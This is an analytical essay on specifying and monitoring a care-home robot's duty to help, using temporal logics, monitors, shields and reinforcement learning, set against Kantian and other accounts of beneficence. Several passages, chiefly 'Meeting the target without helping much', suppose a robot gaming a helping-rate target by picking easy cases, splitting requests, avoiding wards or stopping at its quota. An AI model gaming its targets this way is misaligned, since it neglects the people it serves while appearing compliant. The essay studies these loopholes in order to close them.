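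The experiment measured how much memory the monitors used, so we can't conclude from it whether the network treated the groups fairly. Parity would not be enough for beneficence anyway, because a robot that helps neither Anna nor Ben treats them equally. The home would also have to set a minimum rate of help.

### A known number of opportunities

A monitor can conclude much more if the length of the record is known in advance. Antonelli and colleagues designed their logic, LTLFS, for series of a fixed length. Their main example is an image generator that must produce six pictures of engineers, three of men and three of women. After three pictures of men, balance is possible only if the next three all show women. If each picture shows a woman with probability 0.25, the chance of that is 1 in 64. If the fourth picture also shows a man, balance is impossible, and the monitor can report this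 two pictures before the end.

LTLFS has one operator for the rate so far and another, written ⊙, that divides the number of occurrences so far by the length of the whole series. This second value is the lowest final rate still possible. The logic compares these values with an exact target, so a target of 30 helps in 100 opportunities would forbid a 31st. For beneficence, the target should be a minimum, and the operator ⊙ can express both verdicts:

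- ⊙₀.₃ help becomes true at the 30th act of help, when success is certain.
- ⊙₀.₇₁ ¬help becomes true at the 71st refusal, when failure is certain.

One of these must happen by the hundredth opportunity. Until then, the home can calculate what share of the remaining opportunities the robot must take. It can also calculate the chance of success if it assumes that the robot is equally likely to help at each opportunity, regardless of what it did at the others. Antonelli and colleagues give a formula for the probability of one exact final count, and adding the results for 30, 31 and so on gives the chance of reaching at least 30. The last column assumes that the robot helps with probability 0.3 at each opportunity.

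| Record so far | Still needed | Share of remaining opportunities | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 helps in 50 | 0 of 50 | 0% | certain |
| 24 helps in 80 | 6 of 20 | 30% | 58% |
| 20 helps in 80 | 10 of 20 | 50% | 5% |
| 10 helps in 80 | 20 of 20 | 100% | about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 9 helps in 80 | 21 of 20 | impossible | 0 |

The required share is perhaps the most useful number for a supervisor, because it shows how free the robot still is to refuse. If the robot has helped 10 times out of 80, it has not failed yet, but it must help every time until the series ends.

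The method depends on knowing the number of opportunities in advance. If the home sets a minimum rate for each calendar month, it does not know how many needs will arise, so it may have to wait until the month ends to judge whether the robot met the rate. Dividing the log into blocks of 100 opportunities, however long each takes, avoids this problem. But a robot can then meet the minimum in two consecutive blocks and still refuse 140 times in a row, by helping at the first 30 opportunities of one block and the last 30 of the next.

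### What monitoring costs in latitude

A window, a deadline or a floor on the running balance lets a monitor detect neglect, because each creates a moment at which the robot has definitely failed. This always removes some of the robot's latitude to decline. Suppose extra help can never cause a violation. If a record of help and refusals proves a violation, the first entry that made the violation certain must be a refusal. Just before that entry, the robot could still have met the requirement, but only by helping, so it was not free to decline at that opportunity.

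The converse also holds. If refusing the next opportunity never makes the requirement impossible to meet, then no series of refusals does, and no finite record can prove a violation. A requirement that always leaves the robot free to refuse any given opportunity is therefore a liveness property. It may still forbid unlimited neglect over an infinite run, as a minimum long-run rate does, but a supervisor can never report that neglect as a violation.

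Kant's latitude need not be that broad. The first of the five requirements is only that one ordinary refusal must not violate the duty by itself. When the robot refuses for the 71st time in a block of 100, the violation results from all 71 refusals together. The choice of which opportunity becomes compulsory seems arbitrary, because the 71st resident may only want a chair moved, while some of the 70 refused earlier had more serious needs.

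Longer blocks leave more latitude and delay detection. With a target of 0.3 and a hundred opportunities a day, a robot that stops helping altogether at the start of a block fails

- at the 8th refusal, within two hours or so, if a block has 10 opportunities
- at the 71st, on the same day, if it has 100
- at the 25,551st, after more than eight months, if it has 36,500, or one year's worth.

A robot whose behaviour varies at random must also help at more than the required rate to meet a block's quota reliably. If it helps with probability 0.3 each time, it falls short of 30 helps in about 46% of blocks of 100. Raising the probability to 0.38 reduces this to about 4%.

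The home could instead treat a poor block as an alarm. The duty would remain a long-run rate, and a poor block would give the supervisor a reason to investigate without implying that the robot had done wrong. If the alarm sounds only when the robot helps fewer than 20 times in 100, a robot that helps with probability 0.3 sets it off in 0.9% of blocks. This preserves the robot's latitude, but someone has to decide what counts as neglect after the alarm has sounded.

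The table lists the definite verdicts a monitor can reach without a model of the robot. Except where noted, the record may continue forever and needs may keep arising.

| Requirement | Can a monitor report a violation? | Can it report success? |
|---|---|---|
| LTL: G(need → help) | yes, at the first refusal | no |
| LTL: GF help | no | no |
| LTL with a deadline: help within six steps of every fall | yes, when a deadline passes | no |
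| Frequency until: help U^0.3 review | no | yes, at a suitable review |
| Frequency until, negated: ¬(¬help U^0.7 review) | yes, at a review | no |
| Minimum long-run rate, including G^0.3 help and conditional frequency | no | no |
| Running rate: G P≥30% help | yes | no |
| LTLFS, adapted: at least 30 helps in 100 opportunities | yes, at the 71st refusal | yes, at the 30th act of help |
| Direct window condition with a stated length | yes, when a window stays open too long | no |
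| Window condition that applies only from some point on, or with no stated length | no | no |
| Floor on the running balance, with or without a cap | yes | no |
| Discounted average of at least 0.3 from the start | yes, but with no maximum wait | yes, but with no maximum wait |
| The same, with a factor of 0.9 and a tolerance of 0.005 | yes, by the 44th observation | yes, by the 44th observation |
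| Discounted average of at least 0.3 from every opportunity | yes, but with no maximum wait | no |
| Bounded STL: C³_[0,9](h ≥ 1) | yes, at the eighth week that falls short | yes, at the third good week |
| Discounted average of the robot's probabilities of helping | only with some chance of error | only with some chance of error |

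## How does an agent behave when it is built to meet such a target?

To build a robot that helps often enough, a designer can compute a strategy from a model, train the robot with rewards, or add a program that overrides the robot's decisions. With any of these methods, the robot can still meet its target in a way that the people running the home did not intend.

### Strategies that have to keep counting

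Forejt and Krčál require their network service to go into maintenance infinitely often and to answer queries with a long-run frequency of 1. In the waiting state, a controller either keeps waiting or starts maintenance, which takes one step. A query arrives at the next step with probability 0.5, and the service cannot answer a query that arrives during maintenance.

No controller with finite memory can meet both requirements. If it keeps starting maintenance, it does so at a positive long-run rate, which leaves a fixed share of the queries unanswered. A controller with unbounded memory can meet both by counting its visits to the waiting state and starting maintenance on visits 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, as the doubling robot does. The share of missed queries then tends to zero.

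The difficulty arises only at the best possible value. Najib proves that if an agent can guarantee some average together with an LTL formula, it can guarantee any lower average with finite memory. To adapt his example, suppose the robot scores 1 for each step on the ward and 0 for each step in the workshop, where it must return infinitely often for inspection. Without memory, it can at best alternate, for an average of 1/2. With two memory states, it can spend two steps on the ward for each inspection, for an average of 2/3. An average of 0.99 takes 99 memory states and 0.999 takes 999, because the robot has to count its steps on the ward. Najib shows that, for a fixed model and formula, the memory needed grows at most in proportion to the denominator of the target.

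A robot can also use randomness instead of a counter. If it leaves the ward with probability 1/99 at each step, it needs no memory and its long-run average is still 0.99 with probability 1, but it can go arbitrarily long without an inspection.

Now suppose the robot scores 1 for each step of its scheduled rounds and 0 for each step of help, and must satisfy only GF help. The best possible average is again 1, which the robot can reach only if help becomes vanishingly rare. An ideal optimiser could therefore behave exactly like the doubling robot. If the requirement is G^0.3 help instead, the best average is 0.7, and a fixed cycle of three acts of help and seven refusals achieves it.

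A strategy can meet a frequency target and still include pointless refusals. Forejt and Krčál consider a controller that may decline queries and does so on the i-th occasion with probability 1/2ⁱ. On average, it declines at most one query over the whole run, so its refusals don't affect the long-run frequency.

Nakagawa and Hasuo point out that with discounting, there may be no best strategy. For example, the formula F help ∧ G_η ¬help requires the robot to help eventually but rewards delay. With weights of 0.9ⁱ, its value is 1 − 0.9ⁱ if the robot first helps at step i, and 0 if it never helps. The robot can therefore always score higher by waiting another step, as long as it eventually helps. Because of this, Nakagawa and Hasuo look for a run within a chosen margin of the best value. With a margin of 0.01, the robot could first help at step 44.

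### Training with rewards

A reinforcement learning agent can learn without a model of its environment. The usual training maximises a discounted sum and regularly returns the agent to a starting state. *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (2025) shows that a policy's discounted average, with discount factor λ, equals its long-run average in a world that restarts at random with probability 1 − λ at each step. Training with a discount factor of 0.9 therefore prepares the robot for runs of ten steps on average.

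Discounting can also favour the wrong policy. Suppose the robot has to bring a resident's glasses, and it matters only whether they arrive. The lift takes one step but has a 20% chance of trapping the robot for good, while the ramp takes five steps and always works. With a factor of 0.9, the lift scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and the ramp 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, so the robot learns to take the lift. A factor of 0.99 reverses the order, but a long enough ramp would reverse it again. *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability* (Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues, 2026) cites a general proof that, when the agent does not know the transition probabilities, no translation of such goals into discounted rewards preserves the optimal policies, or even near-optimal ones.

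However, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proves, under an assumption common in the field, that a reward can be designed so that the policy with the highest discounted reward also has the highest probability of satisfying an LTL formula. Several earlier designs need a discount factor close to 1, and how close depends on the environment. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) object in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that the agent does not know the environment in advance, and that learning becomes less stable as the factor approaches 1.

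Kazemi and colleagues instead train the agent on its long-run average reward, in a single run without restarts. They translate the formula into an automaton and give the agent a reward of 1 whenever the automaton makes an accepting transition, which for GF help means every time the agent helps. A run satisfies the formula if it contains infinitely many accepting transitions.

An agent that is never restarted must be able to recover from its mistakes, and the automaton can prevent this. If the robot must settle permanently in either the east or the west wing, the automaton may commit to the east, and the agent can no longer find out whether the west would have been better. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that resets the automaton but incurs a penalty. If the penalty is large enough, the agent maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, provided that its choices depend only on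 the current states of the environment and the automaton. Otherwise, it could reset at ever longer intervals and receive the same average reward while violating the formula.

The method applies only to formulas that no finite record can violate, so it covers GF help but not deadlines or windows. A robot that learned this way in a real home would make its early mistakes with the residents, and those mistakes would not affect whether it met the target.

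Kazemi and colleagues compared their average-reward method with two discounted methods on a set of small test problems, running all three without restarts. For each method and problem, they trained with 200 random combinations of settings, for 10 million steps each. On many problems, none of the 200 combinations worked for the discounted methods. For the average-reward method, some combinations on every problem produced a policy that satisfied the formula with probability 1. When the researchers allowed the discounted methods restarts and tuned all settings by hand, the results were mixed. The average-reward method took 1 second on one problem, where the discounted methods took 10 and 20 seconds, but it took 16 seconds on another, where they each took about 3.

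If only help earns a reward, however, the best policy under average-reward training is to help at every opportunity rather than just often enough, which leaves the robot no latitude. Kazemi and colleagues also consider agents that should pursue a second goal, such as the robot's rounds, as far as the formula allows. During training, the agent collects its ordinary reward until an internal switch flips at random. It then receives a penalty at every step until it makes an accepting transition. On a two-state problem like the workshop example, the learned policy satisfied the formula with probability 1 and earned an average reward of 0.999, against an optimum of 1. The agent can reach the optimum exactly only if the switch flips less and less often, which for the care-home robot would mean ever rarer calls to help.

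### Overriding the robot's decisions

A shield is a program that checks each decision of another system and may change it before it takes effect. In *Fairness Shields*, Cano, Henzinger and colleagues (2024) built shields for classifiers that accept or reject applicants one by one. The shield guarantees that the acceptance rates of two groups differ by no more than a set amount at the end of a fixed period. Each override carries a penalty, and the shield minimises the expected total penalty by working backwards from the end of the period, using only the numbers of applicants and acceptances in each group.

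Cano and colleagues tested the shields on classifiers trained on four benchmark datasets, including census and credit records, in 30 simulated runs. Without a shield, the classifiers exceeded the permitted difference in 44% of cases after 100 decisions. Under a second standard, which compares only applicants who deserve acceptance, they exceeded it in 65% of cases after 75 decisions. With a shield, they never exceeded it under either standard. For a permitted difference of 0.1, the overrides lowered accuracy by at most 9 percentage points under the first standard, but by 2 to 60 points under the second.

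A similar shield could guarantee 30 acts of help in every 100 opportunities. If every override carries the same penalty, intervening early has no advantage, because the robot may still help without being forced. If the robot never helps voluntarily, the shield can allow 70 refusals and then force 30 acts of help in a row.

A guarantee that holds in each period may not hold overall. To adapt an example from *Fairness Shields*, suppose Anna makes one of the first ten requests and Ben makes nine, and the robot refuses them all. Of the next ten, Anna makes nine and Ben makes one, and the robot meets them all. The robot helps both residents at the same rate within each period, but overall it has met nine of Anna's ten requests and one of Ben's ten. Minimum rates do not have this problem, because if each resident's rate is at least 0.3 in every period, it is at least 0.3 overall.

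Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, distinguish the range in which a running average must stay from the value it should approach in the long run. A "naive" shield intervenes only when the average is about to leave the range. In a simulation with two groups, whose acceptance rates were 0.7 and 0.4 before any intervention, the naive shield kept the measure of bias within its range but missed the long-run target. Energy shields, which intervene at random with a probability that rises as the average moves away from a chosen point, kept the measure within its range and met the target.

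Suppose the robot would help at 10% of opportunities if left alone, and the home wants a long-run rate of 0.3. By the paper's formula, the shield must turn (0.3 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.1), or about 22%, of refusals into help when the running rate is at 0.3. One suitable rule overrides refusals with probability 2.47 × (0.6 − x)², where x is the running rate and is below 0.6. The shield then overrides 89% of refusals when the robot has never helped, 40% at a rate of 0.2 and none at 0.6. Even if the robot later refused everyone, the shield would keep its long-run rate at about 0.27 or higher. (The original shields also turn acceptances into rejections when the average is too high. A shield for beneficence should not do this.)

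This approach leaves the robot more latitude than a quota does, because no particular opportunity to help becomes compulsory. But the home can be confident only to a chosen degree, rather than certain, that the robot will stay within the range. The shield also reacts slowly to neglect that begins late in a long record.

### Enforcing ethical rules

In *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, De Sanctis, Filippone and colleagues (2026) enforce rules of the same type as ALMI's while a robot is running. Their robot helps patients with diabetes follow a diet and exercise programme. If a patient stops exercising, the robot shows the next exercise after a minute. If the patient has done too few repetitions, it encourages them instead, and if it has already encouraged them, it asks how they want to continue. If the exercise has caused a physical problem, it suspends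 the session and alerts a nurse. A separate program works out which obligation applies in the current situation and passes it to the robot.

The researchers ran 750 tests with randomly chosen situations and nine rules. The program selected the correct obligation every time, and the robot received it after 76 milliseconds on average. They also demonstrated the system on a humanoid robot, though without the time limits that the rules can contain.

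"Correct" here means the obligation followed from the rules. Four experts reviewed the rules, but De Sanctis and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may miss situations that matter ethically. The tests also did not measure how much the patients benefited. Each rule responds to the current situation, so the system does not control how often the robot helps over time. The home could add a rule that requires help whenever someone needs it and the helping rate is below 0.3, but the program would then work much like the naive shield.

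### Meeting the target without helping much

If the home requires a helping rate of 0.3 and otherwise rewards the robot for progress on its rounds, the robot can meet the target by choosing easy cases, splitting one act into several, or avoiding places where people need help. These possibilities follow from how the rate is calculated, and none of the experiments above tested for them.

On a day with seven needs that take a minute each and three that take half an hour each, meeting any three gives a rate of 0.3. Three short ones take three minutes and three long ones take an hour and a half, so the robot does better on its rounds if it chooses the short ones. Weighting needs by the time they take changes the choice. The needs add up to 97 minutes, so the robot must provide at least 29.1 minutes of help, and the short needs take only seven in total. The robot has to meet one long need, but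 it can refuse the other nine requests.

An agent can raise its rate by splitting one need into several. Suppose a robot has refused seven requests, and a resident then asks for tea. If the robot brings everything at once, it has met one need out of eight, a rate of 0.125. If it makes separate trips for the cup, the milk and the sugar, and each is logged as a need, the rate is 3 out of 10, or 0.3, and the robot meets its target. Weighting the needs prevents this if the three parts together count for no more than the whole request.

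Avoidance, which was also available to Bacchiani's frozen-lake agent, leaves the rate intact but reduces the amount of help. On a route with 20 needs a day, the robot must help six times, but on a route with five, only twice. Comparing residents may not reveal the problem. *Fairness Shields*, by Cano and colleagues, sets the bias to zero if one group has made no requests, so a robot that never enters Ben's wing would count as treating Anna and Ben equally.

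The robot can also stop helping once it has met its quota, such as 30 acts of help in a block of 100 opportunities. The argument for expecting this is mathematical. If every step spent helping is taken from the rounds, any help beyond the minimum lowers the robot's score. The closest experimental evidence is Cano and colleagues' simulation, in which the naive shield missed the long-run target. But that shield was correcting a decision-maker with fixed habits, so the simulation does not show that an agent would learn to stop.

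## Can any rate or average capture the duty of beneficence?

A robot can meet its helping target without picking easy cases or avoiding the wards and still fall short of what beneficence requires. Whether it does depends on what kind of duty beneficence is. In *Imperfect Duties, Group Obligations, and Beneficence*, Schroeder (2014) sees "virtually no philosophical consensus" on what imperfect duties are, and the main accounts give a helping rate very different roles.

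### Adopting an end

For Kant, beneficence is a duty to adopt the happiness of others as an end. An end is not an amount of action, so no rate can be the same thing as an end. A rate might still describe how a person with that end behaves, if we knew how often such a person may decline to help.

Kant's interpreters disagree about this, largely because of two adjacent sentences in the *Metaphysics of Morals*. The first lets the agent choose how to pursue the end and how much to do for it. The second adds that a wide duty permits no exceptions to the maxim, but only lets one maxim of duty limit another, as when love of one's parents limits love of one's neighbour.

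Galvin explains that the stricter readers, Kleingeld and Timmermann, rely on the second sentence for their view that only another duty excuses a refusal to help. In Kleingeld's example, a student may study for an exam instead of helping others, because she also has a duty to develop her talents, but she may have to stop studying to help an injured hiker. Timmermann also allows a choice between equally good means, so a donor may choose either of two effective charities but must give.

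This strict reading needs no target rate. If *excused* marks the steps at which another duty takes priority, the formula is G((need ∧ ¬excused) → help), and the helping rate over unexcused opportunities must be 1. The difficulty is then deciding which steps count as excused. The robot's scheduled rounds would probably count, because other residents depend on them, but standing idle with a full battery would not.

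Galvin replies that Kant mentions parents only as an example. Someone's maxim can be to help others, but not on every occasion and not when helping would be too burdensome. If everyone adopted this maxim, that person might sometimes go without help, but they can will an uncertain supply of help without contradiction. Galvin adds that people can nearly always do something for somebody, so the strict reading would leave them hardly any free choices. But Kant says it is morally indifferent what people eat, provided it agrees with them.

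A minimum rate fits Galvin's reading better, but that reading does not specify the rate. Hill (2002), in *Meeting Needs and Doing Favors*, describes beneficence as a "rather minimal, indeterminate requirement" that judgement must supplement. The closest formal counterpart to this requirement is an unspecified long-run helping rate above zero. The doubling robot violates this formula, but a robot that helps once in every million opportunities satisfies it. We could fault the second robot only by using the judgement that Hill adds, which the formula leaves out.

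A minimum rate also implies that any help beyond the minimum is optional. Hill thinks Kant's position arguably allows for meritorious acts that go beyond what the duty requires. Timmermann (2005) denies in *Good but not required?* that any act of wide duty goes beyond duty in a significant sense, and Marcia Baron argues in *Kantian Ethics and Supererogation* that Kantian ethics can do without the category of acts beyond duty. If Timmermann and Baron are right, a specification that gives the same verdict at a rate of 0.3 and at 0.9 leaves out much of the duty.

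*Perfect and Imperfect Duty* also assumes a strict view, on which an agent cannot say "I've done enough for now" by appealing to the duty alone, and must point to some other moral demand. Latitude then means that the agent must also decide whom to help and how to fit the help into a life with other duties. Someone who has met a quota still has to make those decisions.

### What the discretion is for

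Herman treats imperfect duties as parts of a system that also includes property, law and public institutions. On her account, a value guides the agent where a rule cannot. The agent has discretion because the object of the duty requires it, not because discretion benefits the agent.

In her examples, accepting help can leave a person awkwardly dependent, and a very large gift to a colleague can damage a relationship between equals, even if the giver wants nothing in return. Knowing when to hold back is therefore part of doing the duty well.

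In the care home, a resident who is relearning to walk may be better off fetching her own glasses. If the robot holds back for her sake, the log records a refusal, just as it would if the robot had ignored her. The home could stop counting such cases as opportunities, but someone would first have to judge what was good for her. Helping more often can also make things worse, but every minimum rate treats an extra act of help as at least harmless.

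Herman also points out that when private individuals have to do too much moral work, public institutions may have failed. A low helping rate may likewise mean that the home has too few staff, so the rate alone does not show whether the robot or the home is at fault.

### Duties that belong to a group

Schroeder proposes that groups, not individuals, hold imperfect duties. This would explain how beneficence can be strictly binding and yet leave each person free to decline. Suppose the home has four robots. The formula

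G(need → F(help₁ ∨ help₂ ∨ help₃ ∨ help₄))

requires at least one of them to help after every need, though one act of help can still answer several earlier needs. Adding a deadline and a label for each resident would prevent this. No robot violates the group's duty by passing over a need that another one meets, so a single robot's helping rate could even be zero.

Fairness may limit this freedom. In *Saving Lives* (2004), a chapter of *The Moral Demands of Affluence*, Garrett Cullity argues that we are collectively required to help people in need, and that fairness requires each of us to contribute. If 100 needs arise each day, each of the four robots might owe 25 acts of help a day.

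If two robots stop helping, the required rate depends on the theory of fair shares. Brand-Ballard's review of *The Moral Demands of Affluence* describes the view, defended by Liam Murphy, that we should divide the burden among everyone on whom it falls. On this view, the remaining robots would still owe 25 acts each, a rate of 0.25. Cullity objects that those still willing to help can form a new group and must divide the remaining work among themselves, so each would owe 50 acts, a rate of 0.5. A fixed target for each robot cannot express Cullity's view, because what a robot owes depends on what the others do.

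Deontic logic already has a notation for group duties. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, use it in formalising rules for self-driving cars. Their formula obliges a group of cars to give one of its members the right of way, without specifying which.

### Does past help excuse a refusal?

An agent that has already helped many people may meet another person in need. On an iterative view, the agent must consider each new need as though it were the first. On an aggregative view, how much the agent has already sacrificed to help others limits what it still owes.

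Cullity (2009), in *Demandingness and Arguments from Presupposition*, explains how the iterative view becomes so demanding. Nearly everyone accepts that we must save a life when the sacrifice to us is trivial. Because so many people are in desperate need and aid agencies can reach them, we are almost always in that position. Each donation may be small, but together they could take most of what we have. Giving extra weight to our own interests does not solve this, as long as a trivial sacrifice by us still counts for less than someone else's life.

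Logic can also combine many small duties into one large one. In *Automated Kantian Ethics*, Singh (2022) treats being obliged to do A and obliged to do B as equivalent to being obliged to do both. Under this rule, if a volunteer at the home has a separate duty to meet each of 24 ten-minute requests, she has a duty to spend four hours helping.

Cullity takes the iterative view seriously. According to Brand-Ballard, his case for it is that an aggregative view treats everyone in need as a single claimant who has already received something. The reason to help a particular person is that he needs help, and help for others does not weaken that reason.

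Cullity nevertheless rejects the iterative conclusion, by examining what the duty to help presupposes:

1. Other people's friendships and personal projects can give us a duty to help them. If I could easily reunite you with a dear friend, refusing to take the trouble could be wrong.
2. Your interest in something that it would be wrong for you to have cannot give me such a duty.
3. On the extreme view, it is wrong to pursue friendships and projects when we could be helping people in greater need.
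4. If so, an interest in those goods could not give anyone a duty to help, which contradicts the first step.

Brand-Ballard objects to the second step. Suppose you drop a bag of diamonds in a river, and most of them are stolen but some are yours. It may be wrong, all things considered, for me to retrieve the bag, but your interest in your own diamonds is still a reason to do so. Similarly, a drowning man's friendships could remain a reason to save him even if he ought to have given more to others. The objection seems strong, because the argument works only if such an interest loses all its force and isn't merely outweighed.

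In *Requirement* (2004), another chapter of his book, Cullity concludes that his argument rules out an iterative approach but not an aggregative one. The resulting view permits some kinds of personal spending and forbids others. Brad Hooker also defends an aggregative limit in *Ideal Code, Real World* (2000), as part of a theory that judges acts by the rules whose general acceptance would have the best results.

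The choice of a formalism settles part of this question, whether or not the designer has thought about it:

| Requirement | What past help changes |
|---|---|
| G(need → help) | Nothing. Every need makes its own claim, as on the iterative view. |
| GF help, or a minimum long-run rate or mean payoff | Nothing. No particular need makes a claim, but the demand never ends. |
| help U^0.3 review | Enough help before one review releases the robot for good. |
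| Running rate, or a balance without a cap | Past help earns future refusals without limit, as on a strongly aggregative view. |
| Balance between −3 and 3 | Past help earns a limited number of refusals. |
| Direct window condition | Help makes up for earlier refusals but earns no credit for later ones. |
| Discounted average from the start, with a factor of 0.9 | Four initial acts of help release the robot for good. |
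| STL with counting: C³_[0,9](h ≥ 1) | Three good weeks release the robot for the rest of the ten. |

Even the aggregative entries do not quite match the philosophical view, since they count acts or hours of help, whereas the view concerns what the helper gives up. Suppose the volunteer has a free evening of four hours, and each request takes ten minutes. An iterative rule might be

G((need ∧ cost ≤ 10) → help),

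where *cost* is the number of minutes that the present request would take. If requests keep coming, she has no evening left. With *spent* for the minutes she has already given, an aggregative rule might be

G((need ∧ spent < 60) → help),

which lets her stop after six requests.

The aggregative rule does not correspond to any fixed helping rate. Six acts of help are a rate of 1 if there are six requests, 0.25 if there are 24 and 0.1 if there are 60. If the rate is fixed instead, the time required grows with the number of requests. A rate of 0.3 requires 80 minutes of help for 24 requests and 300 minutes for 100, which is longer than the evening.

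Combining the two ideas gives a rule that by the end of the evening, the volunteer must have met 30% of the requests or given an hour, whichever is less. She must then help three times if there are ten requests, and six times if there are a hundred. She can choose which requests to meet, whereas the aggregative rule above required her to meet the first six.

The aggregative limit needs a different justification for a robot. Cullity bases the limit on friendships, projects and other goods that make a human life worth living. If a robot has none of these goods, its best reasons for refusing to help are its other tasks, as on the strict reading of Kant.

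### The easy rescue

A robot with a helping rate of 0.9 must still not ignore a resident who has collapsed beside it. *Perfect and Imperfect Duty* explains this by distinguishing a duty from the particular obligations under it. Beneficence as a whole leaves latitude, but in some contexts there is none, and a particular act of help becomes essential.

The obvious reply is to keep the strict rule G(emergency → help) beside the minimum rate, but the two formulas can interfere with each other. If 30 of 100 needs are emergencies, a robot that meets all of them and refuses everyone else has a helping rate of exactly 0.3. To prevent this, the home should calculate the rate for ordinary needs separately:

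Q≥0.3⟨X help | need ∧ ¬emergency⟩.

Cullity's argument raises a more serious problem, because it is hard to say which needs count as emergencies. In the care home, emergencies are rare and the robot meets them face to face. But a person with a bank account can help to save a stranger's life almost every day. If each of those chances is an emergency, the strict rule becomes the iterative view, and the rate for ordinary needs hardly matters. Limiting the strict rule to people nearby would avoid this, but Cullity argues that directness and immediacy do not make the required moral difference. The reply therefore works where emergencies are few, but as a general account of beneficence it needs a defence of limiting the rule to people nearby.

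### Help from indifference

Cullity defines beneficence as appropriately furthering the welfare of others "from that motive". Herman likewise connects imperfect duties to motive and holds that a grudging repayment is not gratitude at all. Portmore (2023) goes further, arguing in *Latitude, Supererogation, and Imperfect Duties* that fulfilling an imperfect duty consists in forming certain attitudes. On this view, an agent goes beyond the duty by having better attitudes than it requires.

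No formula about a trace can capture this, because any such formula has the same truth value for two agents that produce the same trace, even if one cares about the residents and the other cares only about its score.

Lindner and Bentzen give an example in which the motive determines whether an act is permissible. Bob gives Alice flowers, but only because her delight will please Celia. Their formalisation forbids this because Bob uses Alice as a means and her happiness is not among his goals. If he adds her happiness to his goals, the same gift becomes permissible.

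A defender of the helping rate can reply that the rate is evidence that an agent has the end, not part of what the duty requires. Suppose a robot that cares about the residents would help at each opportunity with probability 0.5, and an indifferent one with probability 0.1. The caring robot is then over a thousand times as likely as the indifferent one to produce a record of helping 30 times in 100 opportunities.

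But this evidence is reliable only if the robot is not aiming at the rate. An indifferent robot with a quota of 30 in each block of 100 opportunities would help exactly 30 times, while a robot that helps with probability 0.5 would help exactly 30 times in only about one block in 43,000. A record that stops exactly at the quota, block after block, is therefore evidence of indifference. The pattern of refusals may be more informative, for instance if the robot mostly refuses when the need is small and helping would demand a lot.

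Hooker and Kim's *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics* suggests a different reply (J. N. Hooker is not the Brad Hooker mentioned above). It treats the programmer, rather than the machine, as the agent with ethical obligations, who must be able to justify the machine's rules. The motive that matters would then belong to the people who run the home, who could adopt the residents' welfare as an end and use a minimum rate as a means to it, as they might set a minimum number of night staff. This answers the objection if the helper is a tool, but not if it is a human or a machine with attitudes of its own.

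A logic can include the agent's purpose and still specify the wrong one. Olson attaches obligations to maxims, so the logic can distinguish between an action done from duty and the same action done for public relations. But its formula for the duty to help keeps the purpose from the maxim being tested, so it requires the agent to help someone in order to have time for leisure. The purpose in a duty of beneficence should instead be the other person's welfare.

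### Where the threshold comes from

The care home could have chosen 0.25 or 0.35 instead of 0.3, so the threshold seems arbitrary. A robot that meets it can also fall short with just one more refusal.

One reply is to use a range. Galvin suggests that a range of sacrifices would comply with the duty, and that people can misjudge that range. The home might treat a rate below 0.1 as neglect and a rate above 0.4 as sufficient, and leave the cases in between to a supervisor. It must then justify two boundaries instead of one, but a small error in either changes whether a supervisor reviews the case instead of turning a pass directly into a failure.

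Another reply is to make the threshold depend on how much the helper can give and how much helping would burden her. Kant ties the extent of a person's sacrifice to their "true needs", and thinks that beneficence shows greater virtue when the benefactor has limited means. If *h* is the hours a volunteer gives each week and *f* is her free hours, the STL predicate h − 0.2f ≥ 0 requires her to give at least a fifth of her free time. A volunteer with two free hours then owes 24 minutes, and one with twenty owes four hours. The requirement now varies with the volunteer's capacity, although the fraction is still a stipulation.

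Neither reply shows that the duty itself specifies a number. This may not matter much for an institution, because it needs some agreed standard, as a road needs a speed limit. Herman describes how people use conventions such as thank-you notes and standard gifts to handle duties that leave the details open. She adds that these conventions often don't quite work, and the agent still has to judge the case. A target rate is a convention of this kind, so a missed target is better treated as a reason to investigate than as proof of wrongdoing.

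### Beneficence in earlier machine ethics

Researchers in machine ethics have mostly avoided the threshold problem by requiring the agent to do the most good it can on each occasion.

Lindner and Bentzen illustrate a wide duty with a drowning case in which Bob can rescue Alice or do nothing. Their version of the categorical imperative forbids using people merely as means. It permits both options, because Bob does not use Alice for anything by ignoring her. Only their "meritorious principle", which requires treating as many people as possible as ends, obliges Bob to rescue her.

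The principle considers how many people benefit but ignores how much each one benefits. If Bob could instead find two people's lost glasses, that would rank above the rescue. Lindner and Bentzen point out a different limitation, which is that the principle cannot require a talented person to work at becoming an artist instead of enjoying a lazy life, because each goal benefits only one person, the agent.

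Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson gave duties numerical scores. In a case that Hooker and Kim discuss, a patient refuses medicine that would make him slightly more comfortable, and a machine must decide whether to notify a supervisor. The scores for harm avoidance, beneficence and autonomy are (0, 1, −2) if it notifies and (0, −1, 2) if it does not. The system used cases that ethicists had judged to learn when a healthcare worker should challenge a patient's decision.

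Hooker and Kim object that such scores do not protect autonomy reliably. If violating one person's autonomy brought other people a total benefit of 10,000, the violation would need a score of −10,001 to be ruled out, even though the person's autonomy had not changed. Their own system has separate principles for autonomy and consistency, and then requires the agent to choose a plan that it can rationally believe will produce the most expected utility. The agent therefore has latitude only between equally good plans.

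*Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) shows how easily a duty to do some good becomes a duty to do the most good. It starts from W. D. Ross's account, which bases duties of beneficence on the fact that we can make other beings better off, but its version for AI agents is "An Agent should maximize aggregate good."

*Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) gives a non-maximising account of when a single interaction with an AI system benefits someone. On this account, an interaction improves a person's set of options if each old option is matched by a new one at least as good, and at least one old option is matched by a new one that is better. More meaningful benefits improve a person's basic capabilities or their ability to pursue a life plan. A definition like this could supply the label *help* for a frequency formula, but it does not determine how often the agent must help.

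Among these formalisations, Shea-Blymyer and Abbas's *Algorithmic Ethics* pays the most attention to time. If I ought to visit an ill relative today or tomorrow and don't go today, I should presumably go tomorrow. In the paper's logic, an agent ought to bring something about if it holds in every future that its best available actions allow. The paper shows that the duty to visit "eventually" does not always carry over, because an agent that acts badly today may face different options tomorrow, and the best of them may not include the visit. It therefore proves rules for carrying duties forward on the assumption that the agent acts optimally, though even then a duty does not always carry forward.

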